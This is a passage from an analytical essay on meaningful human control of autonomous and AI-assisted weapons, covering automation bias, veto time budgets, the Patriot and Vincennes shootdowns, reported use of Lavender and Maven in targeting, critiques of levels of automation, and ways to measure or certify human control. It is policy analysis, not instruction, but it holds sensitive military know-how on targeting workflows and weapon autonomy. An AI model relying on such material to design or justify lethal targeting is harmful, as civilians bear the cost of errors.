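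Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so needed less advice. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The description of the testing was also uninformative in this experiment, because an adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but a supplier who exaggerated its testing would probably have persuaded them too.

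For a rule about human control, the cadets' skill may matter more than their attitude to AI. An operator who can identify an aircraft unaided can compare their own judgment with the computer's. Armed forces that automate a task may find it harder to keep operators skilled at it, because the operators get less practice. People also make more errors from automation bias when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite.

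### Five seconds to object

Even an unbiased operator needs time. Suppose a radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second.

- The missile will arrive in 6,000 ÷ 300 = 20 seconds.
- The system needs 8 seconds to track it and confirm what it is.
- The interception takes 7 seconds.
- The operator has 20 − 8 − 7 = 5 seconds for a veto.

The operator has five seconds to read the display, look for signs of a mistake, decide and press a button. The participants in the aircraft experiments had at least seven seconds just to compare a still picture with a guide, and the civilians did little better than chance even in practice rounds with no time limit. If the missile flew at 600 metres per second, it would arrive in 10 seconds, and the system would be too slow even without a human. If the radar detected the slower missile at 9 kilometres, the operator would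 have 15 seconds instead of five.

In five seconds, an operator could act on a doubt they already had, for example because they knew a friendly aircraft was returning, but could hardly form a new one. For this kind of threat, Singapore's objection in Geneva to constant human control seems correct. People make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose where to point the radar, which aircraft may fly nearby and when the system may fire.

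The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what happens when those earlier decisions are poor. In March an American battery destroyed a British Tornado, and in April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that routinely relied on the automatic settings.

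The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed that the missile was coming for them, and fired. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. A person approved the shot, with more time than in the calculation above, but had almost no basis for questioning the computer's classification.

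In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles at the forces Patriot was defending, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Operating Patriot largely automatically made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more friendly targets than hostile ones.

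Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see such accidents as part of a longer trend. They studied several decades of automation in air defence and concluded that operators often cannot control a particular engagement because they don't understand how the system reaches its decision, don't know enough about the situation, or don't have time to question the result. They also argue that states have come to accept this minimal role as normal simply by using the weapons for so long.

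This conflicts with Horowitz and Scharre's method of deriving a definition of meaningful human control from weapons that states already accept. If Bode and Watts are right, the accepted weapons are a poor guide to what people ought to control. However, their evidence comes partly from well-known disasters and is less informative about the many hours in which air-defence crews watched civilian aircraft pass without firing.

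### A thousand targets to review

A person reviewing targets proposed by a decision-support system may have hours to examine them, but there may be so many that each gets little attention. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer approves every correct one.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets stopped | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets among those approved |
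|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 90 | 9.1 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 | 40 | 4.3 per cent |

Both reviewers are in the loop, and both approved every strike that went ahead, but they differ greatly on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. When there is a decisive reason against a strike, the first reviewer's system usually attacks anyway, while the second's usually does not. Adding another reviewer who also caught 60 per cent of errors would reduce the remaining 40 to 16, but only if the two tended to miss different errors. Skitka's results for pairs suggest that they may tend to miss the same ones.

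One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can review a list of 1,000 in about five and a half hours. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours. An army that wants both speed and careful review therefore needs many more reviewers or fewer targets.

The best-known dispute about such reviews concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

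The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept.

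If that is right, the people with the most control were those who chose the confidence threshold. A lower threshold adds names to the list, and more of them will be wrong. A reviewer can remove some of the errors but did not decide how many there would be. The Israeli military has not published records of individual decisions, so outsiders cannot determine how carefully its analysts reviewed the names.

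The United States uses Maven, a system that combines data from many sensors and helps staff find and identify targets. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each person is therefore responsible for about a hundred times as much work. That may be safe if the computer has taken over only the searching and sorting, as in the Tomahawk prototype, but not if it has also replaced the people who used to notice mistakes.

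American forces used Maven extensively in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues report that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

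One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence it was at fault. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

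The reported causes would have different implications for human control. If old intelligence listed the school as a military building, a careful officer who saw only that intelligence would probably have approved the strike with or without AI. If somebody had warned that it was a school but the warning never reached the officer, the organisation failed to pass on information. If the officer saw the warning but trusted the computer's output instead, that would be automation bias. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to decide.

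### Human error, and checks that work

People also kill the wrong targets when no computer has recommended it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The US Navy's investigation supports at least part of this account. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them.

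A rule that gave the *Vincennes*'s crew more control over the decision would not have saved the airliner. They trusted the computer too little, whereas the Patriot crew trusted it too readily. Operators need some way to tell when to trust the computer, and a system's level of automation does not provide one.

Training can help with this if it addresses the specific mistakes people make, as Skitka's lesson on commission errors did. Training that includes realistic failures might help more, since the Patriot crew had little practice with false alarms.

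Feeling responsible may also help. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in airline-type scenarios. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a commander could produce the same effect by assigning responsibility. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, so an operator may sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that they checked a target.

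Designers can also give an operator information without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots did better with correct advice than with none, but worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid that is not perfectly reliable should display the state of the aircraft and leave the pilot to decide what to do. A targeting display could similarly show recent images, their dates and any nearby schools, without a recommendation.

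*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends that designers keep their approach consistent when they upgrade a system. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with people who know little about AI. This complicates the demand for explainable weapons, because an operator may trust a wrong recommendation more if it comes with a plausible reason.

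Human refusals do sometimes prevent disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

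Petrov could not launch or stop a weapon himself, so this was not strictly a veto. But he had minutes to decide instead of seconds, a second source of evidence and a reason to distrust the alarm. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a button has none of these. There are probably other cases like his that nobody outside the armed forces has heard of, because an operator who rightly refuses an attack usually leaves nothing to investigate, unlike one who wrongly approves an attack that may leave wreckage and bodies.

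## Where does a scale of levels fail to describe military systems?

A level of automation specifies who acts and who may object, but not the other conditions under which the decision is made. An operator with ten minutes, a second sensor and a reason for doubt can therefore be at the same level as one with five seconds and a button. Critics have found several other gaps. There are reasonable replies to most of their objections, but these usually involve adding something to the scale.

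### One number for four tasks

Common definitions of autonomous weapons group very different machines together. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that these definitions cover ships' close-in guns, anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions, along with the Terminators of science fiction. A ten-level scale ought to separate these machines better than the definitions do.

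The table rates four systems on the stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished in 2000. The ten levels apply to the third stage, so the ratings for the other stages are rough. All the ratings are inferences from how the systems work.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | High: a radar searches the sky | High: a computer works out which contacts could hit the ship | Level 6, if the crew has time to object | High |
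| Fire-and-forget Harpy | High: a seeker searches for hours | Moderate: it compares signals with stored parameters | Level 7 or higher | High |
| Software that proposes targets | High: it collects data from many sensors | High: it combines, labels and ranks them | Levels 2 to 4 | Low: people carry out the strike |
| Anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuse | High but crude: it senses only weight | Almost none | Level 10 | High |

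Ranking the four systems by their level at the third stage alone puts the mine first, followed by Harpy, Phalanx and the software. Ranking them by how much analysis the machine does roughly reverses the order. The mine ranks highest on the first measure because nobody can intervene once a truck drives over it, and lowest on the second because it cannot tell a tank from a bus. The mine is therefore the greatest concern for someone worried that nobody can intervene, while the software is the greatest concern for someone worried that people will act on a computer's mistaken assessment.

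Software of this kind is older than the scale. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), SAGE, which directed American air defence from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered an engagement. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units, with no human in between. That increased the automation of the fourth stage, but a level based on the decision to engage would have stayed the same.

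Averaging the stages does not help, because very different systems can have the same average. If each stage were scored from 1 to 10, the target-proposing software might get 9, 9, 3 and 1. A gun whose crew finds and identifies targets by hand before a computer takes over might get 2, 3, 7 and 10. Both average 5.5, halfway between consent and veto, although neither system has a step for consent or veto.

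A defender of levels can assign one to each function instead of one to the whole system. Endsley does this in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* for functions such as combining data, recognising objects, guidance and targeting. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, recount from a US aviation report how several airlines learned that a single level is not enough. The airlines had written explicit levels of automation into their policies for pilots, but found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that have no single order. They revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level.

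Jamieson and Skraaning warn that researchers who use many separate scales may end up describing each arrangement individually, without being able to predict anything about the next one. This matters less for a treaty, whose drafters can regulate target selection and leave navigation alone. But they cannot ignore the earlier stages entirely. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado approved the shot themselves, after the computer had misclassified the aircraft.

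### The same level in a desert and a city

The level also stays the same when the surroundings change, even if the danger changes. A munition that searches for military trucks without supervision, and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military truck, would have the same level everywhere, but the danger to civilians would depend on how many of their vehicles it encountered.

- Five civilian vehicles pass along a desert track during its flight. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.
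- In a city, 2,000 pass in four hours. The chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.
- If the flight over the city lasts one hour, 500 pass, and the chance falls to about 39 per cent.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the munition does not meet a real target first. The munition is at level 7 or higher in all three cases. Commanders can greatly change the risk by choosing where the munition is used and for how long, but the scale does not show this. It also omits the type of target, although mistaking a decoy for a missile is usually less serious than mistaking a family's truck for a rocket launcher.

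*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* therefore treats control of the context as a separate element, alongside awareness, the choice of weapon, predictability and accountability. A rule can also combine context with levels, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions do. This makes up for the lack of context in the scale when a level is one condition among several, but not in a treaty that would ban everything above level 5 or 6 regardless of context.

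Shneiderman (2020) criticizes the ten-level scale more generally for treating any increase in automation as a loss of human control. He separates the two and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. The frigate captain who cleared friendly aircraft from the sector before switching her gun to automatic mode came close to achieving both, since the gun performed nearly every task itself while she still controlled what it could hit.

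For a single decision, however, the trade-off is real, because a gun cannot fire instantly and also wait for a sailor to approve the shot. The scale describes that decision better than Shneiderman's two dimensions do, although the two dimensions better describe the system as a whole.

### Weapons that change level

Assigning one level to each weapon would involve guesswork, because a weapon's level can change with its mode, and some weapons may have modes that outsiders never see in use. A sailor can switch Phalanx from a mode that requires human consent to fire to one that fires unless a human vetoes it. Heller (2023) notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used Russia's Lancet drones or Ukraine's Punishers fully autonomously, because a human normally supervises their missions.

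The level can also change without anyone choosing to change it. For example, a munition might need its operator's approval by radio for each strike. Its designers might have programmed it to respond to jamming by flying home, circling until the link returns, or attacking the best match it can find. While the radio works, all three versions are at the consent level. Under jamming, the first two still never strike without approval, but the third rises to level 7 or higher because the enemy has removed the human from the decision by blocking the signal.

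Some researchers have proposed *adaptive* automation, in which the level depends on circumstances or on the operator's condition. A ship's gun might require the operator's consent to fire when one missile approaches, but allow only a veto when ten do. Changing the level is itself a decision with its own level of automation. If a sailor turns a switch, that decision is at level 1. If the computer changes mode without requesting approval or notifying anyone, the decision is at level 10, even though the shots that follow are at level 6.

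The levels are still valid if people apply them to a particular decision at a particular time. The standard for cars similarly allows a vehicle to have several features at different levels, and the manufacturer assigns each level according to what it intended the feature to do, as Canellas and Haga point out in Communications of the ACM. A rule for weapons would have to go beyond the intended level and cover who may change the mode and what happens when the link fails.

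### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many DoD-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time. People may perform one while a computer performs another, and this division may change between phases of the mission or between ranks in the chain of command. A system can therefore be at several levels at once. The board thought the idea of levels wrongly suggested that designers could build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission.

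The board also objected that the armed services had turned the levels into development plans, with each higher level as the next milestone. Engineers then concentrated on what the computer could do by itself and neglected how it would work with its operator. The board blamed this for brittle designs, which perform well in expected conditions but need extra staff when something unexpected happens.

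The board did not blame Sheridan. It said he had created a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine are interacting at a given time during a mission, and that later readers mistook this for a series of levels, each harder to build than the last.

The board proposed looking at each design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would ask which people a function serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. They would also examine trade-offs, such as performing best in familiar situations versus adapting to surprises.

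This advice is sensible for someone designing or buying a drone, but less useful to someone drafting a treaty, because it does not identify anything to prohibit. The board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and listed automatic return to base after loss of communications among the proven abilities they underused. It also maintained that no fully autonomous systems exist, since humans supervise all of them to some degree. That is true in the sense that somebody launches every Harpy, but campaigners are asking whether anyone can affect the strike after launch.

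The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 four months later without numbered levels, but the idea survived elsewhere, as SAE's scale for cars shows.

### Which person does the scale rate?

A level describes a computer and "the human", but a military attack involves many humans. To study how they divide the work, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof took part in targeting courses and wargames and talked to more than fifty practitioners. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's targeting process.

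Before NATO's six-phase targeting cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, sets political goals and approves broad sets of targets. In the first phase, the joint force commander turns the goals into military tasks. In the second, staff analyse possible targets, check that attacking them would be lawful and useful, and list them in order of priority. In the third, they work out which weapon or other means would have the desired effect on each target. The last three phases cover assigning forces, carrying out the missions and assessing the results. The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

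Target selection, one of the critical functions in the debate about autonomous weapons, is thus spread over several phases. Staff may select a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, and she would rather debate autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons.

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives its author's own views, uses the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon, an aim point and a weather forecast. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to where the bomb can reach the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite.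 The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment of the attack.

The levels below are inferences from Ekelhof's account.

| Who | Decision | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council | Which sets of targets forces may attack | 1 |
| Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders | Whether to attack this compound | 1 to 4, depending on their software |
| Weapons planners | Which bomb to use | 1 to 4, depending on their software |
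| Pilot | When to release the bomb | 4 |

A crewed bomber with an ordinary guided bomb is at about the same level as Phalanx in manual mode if the scale is applied to the pilot, but the attack may be at level 1 if it is applied to the people who approved the compound. Ekelhof concludes that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over its critical decisions, which she calls *distributed control*.

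Others also argue that human control extends beyond the moment of attack. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, relies on this idea to accept weapons that need no human input during the attack. Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, treats human control as the structures people create to manage war, beyond any single engagement. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied recent military operations and found that control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians. It recommends safeguards in targeting, policy and testing as well.

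Uncrewed aircraft can still need many people. The Defense Science Board found that a combat air patrol of uncrewed aircraft often needed about 170 people to support it.

However, Ekelhof's example favours her argument because the compound does not move, staff have approved it by name, and they expect little harm to civilians. When a munition searches for its own targets, staff in the earlier phases can approve only a type of target. Distributing control can also leave nobody understanding the whole situation, as in the earlier example of the crew that shot down a friendly jet.

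The best defence of the scale is that it rates decisions rather than people. Humans make all the decisions about what to attack in the F-16 mission but not in a Harpy mission. The scale shows this difference clearly once somebody has listed the decisions, and Ekelhof's account is valuable because it provides that list.

### One person, many weapons

In a swarm, weapons coordinate with each other, and one person may supervise dozens of them. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, which is mainly about cars, observes that the levels approach focuses on one human and one automated system. That simplification matters much more when the human's attention is divided among many weapons.

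If 40 armed drones each propose three targets an hour, their supervisor receives 120 proposals an hour. At 20 seconds each, checking them takes 40 minutes. With 80 drones, checking each hour's 240 proposals would take 80 minutes, so even a supervisor who never rests could check only three-quarters of them.

The other quarter amounts to 60 proposals an hour. At the veto level, the drones carry out those 60 strikes without anyone having looked at them, while at the consent level they carry out none. Each drone is still nominally at the same level as it would be with its own supervisor, but the veto has no effect on a quarter of the proposed strikes.

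The real situation would probably be worse, because targets tend to appear together. If ten drones each propose a strike at the same moment and the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto, that leaves three seconds to review each strike.

Designers can reduce the load by having the supervisor approve a plan instead of each strike. A supervisor might approve attacks on twelve rocket launchers that staff have identified, and let the swarm assign drones to launchers. The choice of targets is then at the consent level or lower, and only the division of work among the drones is at level 10. That seems acceptable, because the people near a launcher are affected the same way whichever drone hits it.

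Suppose a supervisor approves a swarm's mission against twelve launchers. If the swarm finds a thirteenth and adds it to the plan, the mission is no longer acceptable on the same terms, because nobody has approved that target. A level of automation can therefore describe a swarm only if it refers to the moment when a target enters the plan. Rating the individual drones or the mission as a whole would miss this.

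### The dispute over Kaber's paper

Engineers who study how people work with automation debated levels of automation in a 2018 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article, and other experts replied. They mostly discussed cars, aircraft and industrial plants.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms that Kaber discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. The criticism about responsibility applies directly to weapons. A court that knows a gun was at the veto level knows that a sailor was supposed to be able to stop it, but not whether the sailor had any reason to.

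In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) wants to repair the levels. He says that researchers need to describe how people respond to different levels and use the results to build more detailed frameworks. As an example, he specifies the SAE levels further. His version of level 3 gives the driver more to do, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

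Jamieson and Skraaning thought the concept of levels of automation was itself flawed. Engineers had been dividing tasks between people and machines since Fitts's list of 1951, but after more than 65 years their models still predicted performance poorly in complex workplaces. The few studies of professionals had conflicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that adding detail to the levels would not help if the underlying idea was wrong. They also rejected Kaber's argument that designers should keep the levels until someone finds a replacement, because people can discard a failed theory before they have another.

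Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence about practitioners is mixed. The airlines' experience is persuasive because they had tried the levels in daily operations. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful and nobody said yes. That shows little more than the opinion of one audience, although the speaker's technical group had considered the idea over five or six meetings.

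In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model of stages and levels that he developed with Parasuraman and Sheridan. He argues that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. John Lee, another contributor, doubts that refining the question of "who does what" would be enough and recommends looking at automation from several perspectives.

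Sheridan defended the levels only as a vocabulary, while most of the critics were attacking them as a theory that predicts how well people will perform. He doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between humans and automation, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. This fits his earlier remark that levels were never a prescription for design.

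A legal rule has to sort weapons into categories that people can apply consistently, and these categories don't need to predict an operator's error rate. Speed limits are useful even though a driver's speed is a poor guide to whether that driver will crash. But lawmakers need separate evidence that a limit prevents harm, and Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the levels of automation do not provide it.

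### When nobody answers

Jamming, overload and distraction can all leave a weapon without a response from its operator. Engineers have to program it either to hold fire in that case (consent) or to strike (veto), so the distinction describes a real design choice. It applies to a ship's gun and to each target that a swarm proposes, whether the person who should answer is a sailor at a console or a general at headquarters.

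Designers could still weaken consent by letting people give it too broadly. If one press of a button approves every strike for the next hour, the weapon is at the consent level when the operator presses the button, but at level 7 or higher for the rest of the hour, because it attacks without further approval. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit each approval to a particular target or an identified group of targets, and make it expire if the weapon loses track of them.

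## Can human control be measured and verified?

A rule that ties each approval to an identified target is useful only if someone can check that crews follow it. A commander, or an official reviewing a new weapon, can watch the crew, read the logs and run tests to find out whether the operator affects what happens. A government that has signed a treaty with a rival needs to know whether the rival is cheating, but it can do very little of this checking.

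### A number for the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcome. It uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an event happens with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two outcomes. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0, and one that happens 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

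For a weapon, let Y be the machine's classification of an object as a target or a non-target, and let Z be what happens, an attack or no attack. The human's share is

H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about whether an attack will happen. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. The score is 0 if the machine's output determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

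If a machine recommends an attack in half of all cases and the operator always agrees, the outcome can be fully predicted from the recommendation, so the operator scores 0. The Sheridan–Verplank scale would still put this weapon at the consent level, because a person approves every strike.

Now suppose the operator overrules 10 per cent of the recommendations at random, both those to attack and those to hold fire. Attacks still happen half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. After either recommendation, the outcome matches it 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and gives the operator a score of 0.47. An arrangement closer to real consent would let the operator refuse attacks but not start one that the machine has not recommended. Overruling 10 per cent of the recommended attacks would then give a score of only about 0.24.

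### Influence without judgment

The score measures influence, and an operator can have influence without using it well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, half of them recommendations to attack. One operator overrules those 100 and ends up with no errors. Another overrules 100 at random, which corrects about 10 errors and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180. Both score 0.47. An operator who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score 0, because the outcome would again be fully predictable from the recommendation.

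A low score does not prove that the operator approves strikes without checking them, either. If the machine made no mistakes during the period measured, a careful operator would have agreed every time and scored 0. An operator who stopped one strike in 10,000 recommendations would score about 0.001, even if that strike would have hit a school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition depends on what would have happened if there had been a reason to hold fire, and an average over ordinary cases can't show that. A commander could test it by slipping known false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operator refuses.

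Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that scans an area and classifies each object as a target or as something that resembles one. One object in five is a target. The operator has some independent information, such as a camera image where the machine uses radar, and makes the final decision. They compare the operator and the machine by their *sensitivity*, the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times the operator's.

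These figures assume an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and combines the two sources of information perfectly. Such an operator defers to a better machine, so a commander may be right to want a small share. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the operator's and designers' thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold.

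The model gives consent and veto the same score because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator always reaches a decision. It therefore can't show what happens when the operator doesn't respond.

### Does the model predict what people do?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. Some students had an easy version of the task and others a hard one. Everyone worked with both a good aid (right 87 per cent of the time) and a poor one (69 per cent).

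| Student's task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model performed well except when students had the hard task and the good aid. These students should have followed the aid almost every time, but they trusted their own judgment too much and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Measured by their share of the outcome, they had nearly four times the optimal level of control under the model. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it is a reason not to set a minimum control score for weapons crews, who could meet it by overruling the computer at random.

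In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) adapted the model and ran a similar experiment with 400 people. Participants contributed less to the outcome when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. How designers present the human's role therefore seems to matter, even where the formula would treat two arrangements alike. However, neither experiment involved soldiers or time pressure, and the most participants could lose was a bonus.

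Measuring a real crew is harder. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early application of the model to a simple automated system, notes that many organisations have too few people in a given job to survey systematically. Wars also change quickly, but the model assumes that the machine, operator and mix of targets stay much the same during data collection.

### Certifying the weapon instead

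Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, worked on the Tomahawk and drone experiments described earlier. She doubts that human control at the moment of attack is worth much. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues instead for "meaningful human certification" and uses two disasters to explain why.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The strike killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to detect the error, even though the target was a fixed building and planners had time to check it.

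In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Someone on the radar aircraft overhead had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

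Cummings thinks human control over a strike on a fixed, well-mapped target matters most when officials approve the target, and that a Tomahawk can then hit it more accurately than a pilot can. People under pressure make terrible mistakes when they attack a moving target that nobody has identified yet, but in 2019 she judged computer vision to be even less reliable. She would therefore require two certifications. People would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and tests would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to surprises better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

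Cummings's argument is strongest for the Black Hawks, since both pilots were in the loop but saw neither the situation nor their own mistake clearly. It fits the embassy less well, because officials had in effect certified the target and the bomb hit where they sent it. A more accurate weapon would only have been more likely to hit the embassy. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes at this stage and replies that the line of accountability is clear, which helps after a strike but would not have saved the journalists.

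"Better than a human" also describes average performance. Machines and soldiers make different mistakes, so a certifier would have to look at which errors remain as well as how many.

### Weapons reviews and changing software

Parties to Additional Protocol I already have a duty that resembles certification. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy, even when officials waive the Pentagon's senior review. No international body checks these reviews, and states do not have to publish them.

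The review of an autonomous weapon depends on its software, its target profile and what the crew can see and do, whereas a rifle can be reviewed largely on its own. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that software companies' early choices, such as whether to build in supervisory controls and records that auditors can follow from simulation to flight, determine whether a proper review is feasible. The Future Society warns that African states that buy these weapons often can't independently verify the software functions that shape targeting, and recommends putting testable conditions in the purchase contract.

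Showing that errors are rare also takes many trials. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a munition mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of no mistakes in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 trials. The reviewer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error, each using a different civilian vehicle, because repeated images of the same vehicle wouldn't be independent trials.

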